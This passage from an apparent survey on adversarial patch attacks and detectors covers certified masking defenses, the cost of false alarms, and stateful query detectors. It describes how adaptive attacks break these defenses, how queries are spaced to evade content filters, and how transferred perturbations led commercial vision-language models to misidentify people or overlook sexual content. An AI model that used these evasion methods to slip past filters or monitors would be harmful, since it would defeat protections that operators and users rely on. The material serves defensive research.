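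1. Compute the saliency map for the predicted class and keep the pixels above a threshold.
2. Fill small gaps between them, and discard any cluster with too small an area.
3. Black out the remaining clusters and classify the image again.

On 400 ImageNet photographs, this method corrected 98% of successful targeted attacks with a patch covering 2% of the image. It corrected only 63% of untargeted ones, which stop as soon as the classifier is wrong and therefore leave a weaker signal. It also misclassified 12% of natural images because it blacked out parts that the classifier needed.

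Hayes found that one way around the defense was to scatter the changed pixels over a larger area, so they no longer formed a dense cluster. The attack still changed 2% of the pixels, but the share of attacks the defense corrected fell from 98% to 73% when the pixels were spread over a tenth of the image, and to 4.6% when they were spread over all of it. An attack spread over the whole image is no longer a patch, and Hayes thought the defense would hold against attackers who had to stay within a small region.

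In *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), Naseer, Khan and Porikli looked for sudden changes in brightness instead. Neighbouring pixels usually differ much more inside a patch than elsewhere, so the defense darkens pixels in such areas:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x)).

Here g(x) measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel, after scaling and a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the defense. A pixel where λg is 0.9 keeps a tenth of its brightness. Where the image is smooth, g is zero and the pixels stay the same. Naseer and colleagues attacked the defense using backward pass differentiable approximation, which uses a stand-in gradient, and found the defense by far the most resistant of the patch defenses they compared.

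Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, broke both defenses. They used the same classifiers as the designers and, like them, allowed patches only in the corners of the image. They attacked saliency masking by computing the gradient as if the masking step returned the image unchanged. For gradient smoothing, they computed the gradient through the smoothing formula, which was enough to guide the attack even though the threshold has no gradient. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under a many-step fast gradient sign attack.

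| Defense and attack | 42-by-42 patch | 52-by-52 patch | 60-by-60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing, attack ignores it | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing, adaptive attack | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Saliency masking, attack ignores it | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Saliency masking, adaptive attack | 13% | 8% | 5% |

So an attacker can defeat saliency masking without leaving the region, contrary to what Hayes had believed. Chiang and colleagues also noticed that saliency masking can do worse on natural images than on attacked ones. With 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 59.3% on images under ordinary attack but only 45.3% on natural images. This is because the defense always removes something, so when there is no patch, it removes part of the object.

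Thresholds of this kind also cause many false alarms because natural features can exceed them, as *Jujutsu* (2021) points out.

### Testing the suspect region on other images

A universal patch works on almost any image, and Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turn that property against it. Their detector cuts out the region that most influenced the classifier and checks whether it changes the classification of other images as well:

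1. Make a heatmap of influence for the predicted class, and keep everything above 15% of its maximum.
2. Classify separate segments of the image to find two other likely classes. Subtract the areas that support those classes, so that less of the real object remains in the cut-out.
3. Paste the cut-out onto a set of clean test images, and count how many now get the predicted class.
4. Paste noise of the same shape onto the same images, and record the classifier's average confidence.
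5. Compare the two numbers with those for natural inputs, and flag the input if they are unusual.

The fourth step is needed because any large cut-out will disrupt other images just by hiding what is in them. If noise of the same shape disrupts them equally, the cut-out is probably harmless.

Chou and colleagues tested the detector on adversarial patches and on triggers for two kinds of tampered network. It caught 96.2% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 4.6% of natural inputs. They also report that it reliably detected a printed patch in a physical test. They then tried seven adaptive attacks, each targeting one component of the system. By their account, an attacker could evade detection only by weakening the patch until it failed on most images.

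That result holds only for universal patches. McCoyd and colleagues made each patch for one image and one position, so it didn't have to fool a classifier in other images or positions. An attacker who wants a single road sign misread could accept that limitation.

### Why one covering mask gives a proof

Since the defender doesn't know where the patch is, a safer method is to cover every possible position in turn. The defender prepares a set of masks such that any allowed patch lies completely under at least one of them. The simplest detector then does the following:

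1. Classify the input.
2. For each mask, grey out that part of the input and classify the result.
3. Raise an alarm if any masked copy gets a different class from the input.

If the classifier gives the correct class y for every masked copy of a natural image x, an attacker who adds a patch to x can't change the classifier's answer without raising an alarm. One mask hides the entire patch, so under that mask the patched image x′ is identical to x and the classifier still answers y. If it gives the unmasked x′ any other class, the two answers disagree and the detector raises an alarm. This holds for any patch, even if the attacker knows how the detector works and has unlimited computing power.

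A prediction made with only part of the patch masked proves nothing, because the attacker controls the pixels that still show and might use them to decide the class. The masks must be larger than the patch unless the defender moves them one pixel at a time. For example, along one side of a 32-pixel image, a 7-pixel-wide mask starting at pixel 0 covers pixels 0 to 6, so it hides a 5-pixel-wide patch that starts at 0, 1 or 2. The next mask has to hide a patch starting at 3, so the mask can move three pixels at most. Masks starting at 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 24 hide every patch that starts at 26 or earlier. One more mask, starting at 25 and reaching the edge, hides the last possible patch, which starts at 27. The defender needs ten positions along each side, or 100 masks in all.

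In general, a mask of width m moved in steps of s hides every patch of width p if m ≥ p + s − 1. Larger masks save computation but hide more of the object, which makes natural images more likely to cause disagreement. For the same 5-by-5 patch:

| Mask | Step | Number of masks | Share of image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 1 | 784 | 2.4% |
| 7 by 7 | 3 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 9 by 9 | 5 | 36 | 7.9% |
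| 12 by 12 | 8 | 16 | 14.1% |

### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

McCoyd and colleagues introduced the masking method in 2020. They called it the Minority Reports defense, after the minority of masked copies that are still classified correctly when a patch has changed the results for all the others. Their 7-by-7 mask moves one pixel at a time, so for any 5-by-5 patch, nine neighbouring mask positions in a 3-by-3 block each cover it completely. For every such block, the detector averages the classifier's confidence in each class, leaving out the lowest of the nine values. The block votes for a class if that class's average reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The detector raises an alarm if blocks vote for different classes.

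Using nine masks instead of one makes the detector less sensitive to a single mistake on a natural image and slightly changes the proof. An image is certified if every block votes for the same class, because the block that hides the patch will still vote for that class. If one block abstains, the attacker could put the patch there and might change all the other votes.

In the published description, the masks stay inside the image, so only one of them fully hides a patch in the extreme corner, while the proof requires nine. Unless the code lets masks extend past the edge, the guarantee covers only patches at least two pixels from it.

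The method also needs a classifier trained on partly hidden images. McCoyd and colleagues found the defense extremely ineffective without that training. The larger problem was the amount of computation, since every mask requires a full run of the classifier.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, reduced the cost by masking the network's features instead of its input. They use a network in which each feature depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a small block of features. For a patch of width p, windows of width r and a spacing of s pixels between neighbouring windows, a mask of

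w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features on each side is always large enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 8, that is 64/8 = 8 features. The network extracts the features once, and only the last, cheap step is repeated for each mask. Xiang and Mittal put the cost on CIFAR-10 at a hundredth of that of Minority Reports.

The detector ignores predictions on masked images when their confidence is below a threshold τ, which prevents many false alarms. However, an image is certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ. Raising τ therefore improves accuracy on natural images but reduces the number that are certified.

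The table gives results for both detectors at different thresholds, counting a false alarm on a natural image as an error. It also includes certified classifiers for comparison. These classifiers label every input, and certifying an input requires a proof that it is still labeled correctly with the patch. Chiang and colleagues built the first of these classifiers using interval bound propagation.

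| Dataset and patch | Method | Accuracy on natural images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 by 5 | Classifier, Chiang and colleagues | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| | Detector, McCoyd and colleagues | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| | | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 by 5 | Detector, McCoyd and colleagues | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| | | 93.9% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 (2.4%) | Classifier, Chiang and colleagues | 47.8% | 30.3% |
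| | Classifier, BagCert | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| | Detector, McCoyd and colleagues | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| | | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| | Detector, Xiang and Mittal | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| | | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 2% | Detector, Xiang and Mittal | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| | | 96.9% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet, 2% | Classifier, PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| | Detector, Xiang and Mittal | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| | | 62.9% | 28.0% |

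On ImageNet, the detector beats the best certified classifier in the comparison on both measures. However, the network with small windows is a weak ImageNet classifier, which limits the detector's scores.

### Vision transformers

Later detectors went back to masking the image but used vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. One type, the masked autoencoder, learns by filling in missing tiles, so it is trained on incomplete images. PatchCensor and ViP use vision transformers and raise an alarm if any predictions disagree. Their reported certified accuracies on ImageNet with a 2% patch are 69.4% and 74.6%, respectively.

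Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested the plain rule on different networks. With a 16-by-16 patch on ImageNet, the rule certified 61.1% of images with a convolutional network, 68.9% with a vision transformer and 71.7% with a masked autoencoder. The networks' ordinary accuracies differed much less, from 80.4% to 82.5%.

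The plain rule can't certify an image if any of its masked copies is misclassified. In one example from the paper, the classifier correctly labels a speed limit sign as 50 km/h but labels some masked copies as 100. An attacker can put a patch where one of those masks would hide it and make the classifier label the whole image and all the other copies as 100 too. All the predictions then match, so there is no alarm.

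Zhou and colleagues' detector, HiCert, adds a second reason for an alarm. It flags an input if any masked copy gets a different class, and also if any copy gets the same class with a confidence below τ. An image is certified if every masked copy with a wrong class has a confidence below τ. To see why this works, look again at the copy in which the mask hides the patch, which the attacker can't influence:

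- If that copy gets the true class, it disagrees with the attacker's wrong class, and the detector raises an alarm.
- If it gets a wrong class other than the attacker's, it disagrees too.
- If it gets the attacker's class, its confidence is below τ, which also raises an alarm.

The table shows their results on ImageNet with a masked autoencoder and a 32-by-32 patch, which covers 2% of the image. The classifier alone was right on 82.5% of images. The certified accuracy in the second column includes images that the detector flags even without a patch, while the last column excludes them.

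| Detector | Certified accuracy | Correctly classified natural images flagged | Certified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

HiCert has the highest certified accuracy of the detectors in the paper, but partly because it flags natural images. Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy with detection, like McCoyd and colleagues' certified accuracy, counts a refused natural image as a failure. By that standard, the plain rule is better at every threshold in the table. HiCert suits systems in which an unnoticed error does far more harm than a false alarm. At τ = 0.8, it also flagged about 94% of the natural images that the classifier got wrong, compared with 62% for the plain rule.

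Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors with an ordinary patch attack that had full access to the classifier, which they believe nobody had done to certified patch detectors before. McCoyd and colleagues had suspected that many images they could not certify were safe anyway, but these attacks suggest otherwise for ImageNet. With 32-by-32 patches, nearly every image that the plain rule could not certify was vulnerable. Across the patch sizes tested on ImageNet, the attack evaded the plain rule on more than a quarter of images and HiCert on less than a fifth. In one test, HiCert at τ = 0.8 stopped the attack on 94% of images, compared with 67% for the plain rule.

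These detectors are now fast enough for some practical uses. HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks, and Zhou and colleagues report that using fewer, larger masks can cut the time to 0.02 seconds without much loss.

The proof applies to a classifier that gives one label per image. Patches can also make objects invisible to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Masking is harder to apply to object detectors because a mask may completely cover a small object and change the list of boxes, even in an image with no patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites both empirical and certified defenses for object detectors. Another method, Demasked Smoothing, uses the masking rule for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

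### What the certificate assumes

The proof fails if no mask covers the whole patch, which can happen when the patch is larger than expected. Suppose the attacker uses a 6-by-6 patch against the 100 masks designed for 5-by-5 patches. Along each side of the image, the patch has 27 possible starting points, and the masks fully cover it from only 19 of them. At about half of all positions (368 of 729), every mask leaves part of the patch visible. The attacker can choose one of these positions, where the detector may still raise an alarm but is no longer guaranteed to.

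A defender who allows for larger patches has to use larger masks and certifies fewer images. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the plain rule certified 81.7% of images against a 16-by-16 patch and about 41% against a 112-by-112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. HiCert's rate fell from 87.4% to about 55%.

Shape matters in the same way. The 7-by-7 masks can cover a 5-by-5 square, but not a line one pixel wide and 25 long, which has the same number of pixels. McCoyd and colleagues' defense can handle other shapes only if the defender knows them in advance and builds masks to match. Interval bound propagation adapts more easily, because the defender can recompute the bounds for a new shape without retraining. Chiang and colleagues did so for their classifier with shapes of about 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, its certified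 accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. On MNIST, it was 59.7% for squares and 32.4% for lines.

Two patches far apart also defeat a detector designed for one, because no single mask hides both. The defender can apply two masks to each copy of the image, but 100 masks form 4,950 pairs, and each pair requires another copy to check. When Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert against two patches and against rectangular patches, certified accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points and false alarms rose modestly.

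Certified accuracy is measured on natural test images whose labels the defender knows. A deployed system receives only the input and can't determine whether the proof covers the original, unpatched image. An input that raises no alarm may therefore be an attack on an uncertified image, even if the patch meets every assumption.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, is designed to recover the right label instead of refusing to give one, and to prove that label correct even if the input already contains a patch. The proof has to cover every image one patch away from the input. If the input is already patched, some of those images are two patches away from the original, so the method uses up to four masks at once. On ImageNet with a 16-by-16 patch, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on patched inputs, compared with 0% for the best earlier method. It assumes that every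 input is either a natural image or a natural image with a single patch.

These guarantees don't stop an attacker from causing refusals. Any patch that changes the classifier's answer on a certified image sets off the alarm, so an attacker who wants a car to hand control back to its driver needs only an ordinary adversarial patch.

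## What an imperfect detector is worth when attackers can try again

Published tests usually allow one attempt per image, and nothing happens to the attacker if the detector flags the image. In real use, attackers can often try again, and the system can respond to an alarm. These differences can determine whether a detector is useful or worthless. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that work on defenses should make such rules explicit, including who moves first and whether the game repeats.

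### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks, every attack would otherwise fool the classifier, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. If failed attempts carry no penalty, a few dozen uploads are usually enough to get past the detector. If the first alarm closes the account, the attacker needs 20 accounts on average.

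| Share of attacks caught | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Average accounts, closed at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| 95% | 14 | 45 | 20 |
| 99% | 69 | 230 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,302 | 1,000 |

The attacker's work depends on the share of attacks missed, so going from 95% to 99% makes the attack five times as expensive.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Most detectors give the same image the same score every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help. Misses can also be concentrated on a few images. A detector that catches every attack on 19 photographs and none on a twentieth also catches 95% on average. An attacker who needs one particular photograph accepted will then usually fail however often they try, but one who can use any photograph still needs about 20 attempts.

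More often, the dependence between attempts helps the attacker, who can use each verdict to improve the next attempt. The 95% detection rate may also have been measured on attacks that ignored the detector. The trapdoor detector, for example, caught nearly all such attacks but almost none of those designed to evade it.

An attacker with a copy of the detector can run the attack on their own computer until the copy accepts an image, then submit only that image. The operator sees one input and no alarm, so closing accounts that trigger alarms doesn't stop the attack.

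An attacker without a copy of the target system can still prepare images on public models and rely on transfer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary projected gradient descent on public CLIP models to attack six commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Attacks meant to make a model misidentify a person or overlook sexual content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because an attacker could test variants through a private account and publish only one that works. The experiments don't show whether any of these systems runs a detector, but if one does, the detector failed to stop many of the attacks.

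Some attackers don't need a perturbation. They can submit natural images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A classifier with a 5% error rate fails after 20 images on average, and a detector that looks for perturbations doesn't help because the images contain none. Gilmer and colleagues also drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and submitted the images to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

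### False alarms

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take 21 people working eight-hour days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, but most papers on detectors report results at 1% or 5%.

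The detector is worth having only if the attacks it stops would have done more harm than its false alarms do. With these numbers, letting an attack through must do at least 105 times as much harm as refusing a natural input (9,999 false alarms divided by 95 attacks stopped). That may be true for a door lock but not for a photo album. The calculation also assumes that attackers give up after being caught. If they all keep trying until they succeed, the detector stops no attacks and only produces false alarms.

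Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of accuracy on natural inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors on them do little harm. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended classifier and one that was trained to resist attacks but was less accurate on natural images. The robust classifier was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks, compared with 0.01% in the example above.

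### Responding to an alarm

Refusing the input is the simplest response, but it burdens the person who sent it. A customer can't upload a photograph, or an employee can't get through a door. A mistaken refusal can do more harm than a missed detection. Gilmer and colleagues note, for example, that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than receiving a spam message. The attacker also learns immediately from a refusal that the attempt failed.

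Having a person review flagged inputs shifts the burden to the operator. A small perturbation leaves an image's content visible, so the reviewer can supply the right label without deciding whether the image is an attack. But an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers with harmless inputs that trigger alarms. In some systems, users can do part of the work. Gilmer and colleagues point out that social media users can report prohibited content that a classifier missed, which may make even a weak classifier good enough to use.

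Closing the account sets the attacker back, but honest users trigger alarms too. The table is for the same detector, assuming a 1% false positive rate and independent alarms.

| Alarms before the account closes | Chance that an honest user loses the account within 100 inputs | Average accounts an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 20 |
| 3 | 8% | 7 |
| 7 | 0.007% | 3.3 |

A rule lenient enough for honest users loses most of its deterrent effect. False alarms are probably not independent either, since someone with a scratched lens could trigger one with every photograph.

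A system can also delay its response to hide which input caused the alarm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, suggest closing accounts only when the number of inputs reaches a power of two. By their estimate, each closed account then reveals at most 4.4 bits of information about the detector, compared with about 5.6 bits if the account is closed immediately. But the delay gives the attacker extra attempts, and they might need only half as many accounts.

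### Watching for repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can also make an attack easier to detect. Attackers who see only a system's answers often send thousands of slightly different versions of one image to work out how to change it. Chen and colleagues built a detector that stores each user's past inputs and measures the average distance from a new input to the 50 most similar ones. A separate network, trained to treat images that look alike as close, computes the distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the system closes the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a random stream of training images.

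On CIFAR-10, one standard attack set off 288 alarms per adversarial image. The best adaptive attack, which used a trained network to disguise each query, succeeded 76% of the time and still set off 97 alarms per image. An attacker could avoid the alarms by filling the detector's stored history with unrelated images. At Google's prices at the time, doing this with a history of 10,000 inputs would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500. The detector can't catch attacks prepared offline.

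Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, object that this detector is trivial to defeat because fake accounts are cheap. A later detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects close matches instead of banning accounts. But an attacker can learn from the rejections how different two queries must be to pass. Feng and colleagues do this first, then run a standard attack with its queries spaced that far apart. Against four detectors, their best attacks raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

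Comparing inputs also causes false alarms when honest users send similar images, such as frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check, which tests whether the classifier's probabilities for a group of similar inputs are correlated over time. The probabilities should be correlated in an attack, where each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, but much less so in camera footage.

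Lee and colleagues report true positive rates of 98% to 100% and false positive rates of 3% to 9% against five attacks on ImageNet. Blacklight's false positive rates were 37% to 49%. The paper defines the false positive rate in two different ways, as the share of harmless queries that were flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so these figures don't show how many alarms a large service would get.

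In tests on 20 images from each of two datasets, Feng's method never succeeded against the new detector's first stage within 50,000 queries. But it also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded only 35% to 55% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. The versions of the attack tested were probably weaker than Feng's best. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes another attack, with randomized queries, that Blacklight never detected, although Blacklight caught competing attacks at least 95% of the time.

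### Evidence from deployed systems

Little is public about how deployed systems handle repeated attacks. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that social media sites and app stores publish few details about their filters. The researchers instead estimated the burden on attackers from published rules. Meta's rules, for example, restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while users could put 1,000 photographs in an album. The researchers guessed that a flagged upload is 1,000 to 10,000 times as burdensome as an accepted one.

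Existing attacks did badly by this measure because the filter flagged half or more of their queries. Many of them use binary search to find the boundary between flagged and accepted images. Searching 1,000 positions this way takes about ten queries, of which the filter flags about five. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start on the accepted side and move one position at a time until a query is flagged. This can take hundreds of queries, but the filter flags only the last one.

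They tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 images and perturbations large enough to notice. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while theirs needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account were banned after seven flagged queries, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are projections, because the service sold image classification and did not penalize flagged queries. The test is also only indirect evidence about adversarial example detectors, since filters like this one look for prohibited content, not perturbations.

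Other researchers doubt that these attacks are practical. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that stealthy attacks can make millions of accepted queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the accepted queries also cost something.

### Is partial detection worth having?

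The best argument for imperfect detectors comes from malware detection. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors even though they assume a motivated attacker can fool them. The detectors still catch known kinds of malware used by unskilled attackers, and they help route successful malware to the right experts.

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that defenders have a large advantage when the attacker moves first. An attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces images with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect examples and train a detector on them. Carlini and Wagner didn't discuss in their 2017 study whether the detectors they broke might still work against attacks already in use. An alarm can also serve as evidence. Lee and colleagues mention reporting attackers to the authorities and examining the flagged queries afterwards.

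Another argument for detectors is that they increase the resources an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues reject this when the only added resource is computing time, because a defense is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to make instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Accounts tied to a phone number or payment card are harder to replace than computing time, so Chen and colleagues measure their defense by the number of accounts an attacker loses. Feng and colleagues object that fake accounts are cheap too. The disagreement is partly about the price of an account, which differs between services.

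The number of successes an attacker needs matters just as much. A spammer has to get many messages through, so a filter that stops 95% of them removes most of the profit. A thief with a stolen phone has to fool its face recognition only once, so a 95% detection rate may offer almost no protection if the thief can practise on another phone of the same model.

The remaining objection is that an imperfect detector can create false confidence. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defense easily convince themselves that it works, especially after standard attacks fail. An operator who trusts the resulting detection rate may neglect protections that don't depend on recognizing an attack. Gilmer and colleagues give the examples of a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command and a phone that checks the depth of a face as well as its picture.
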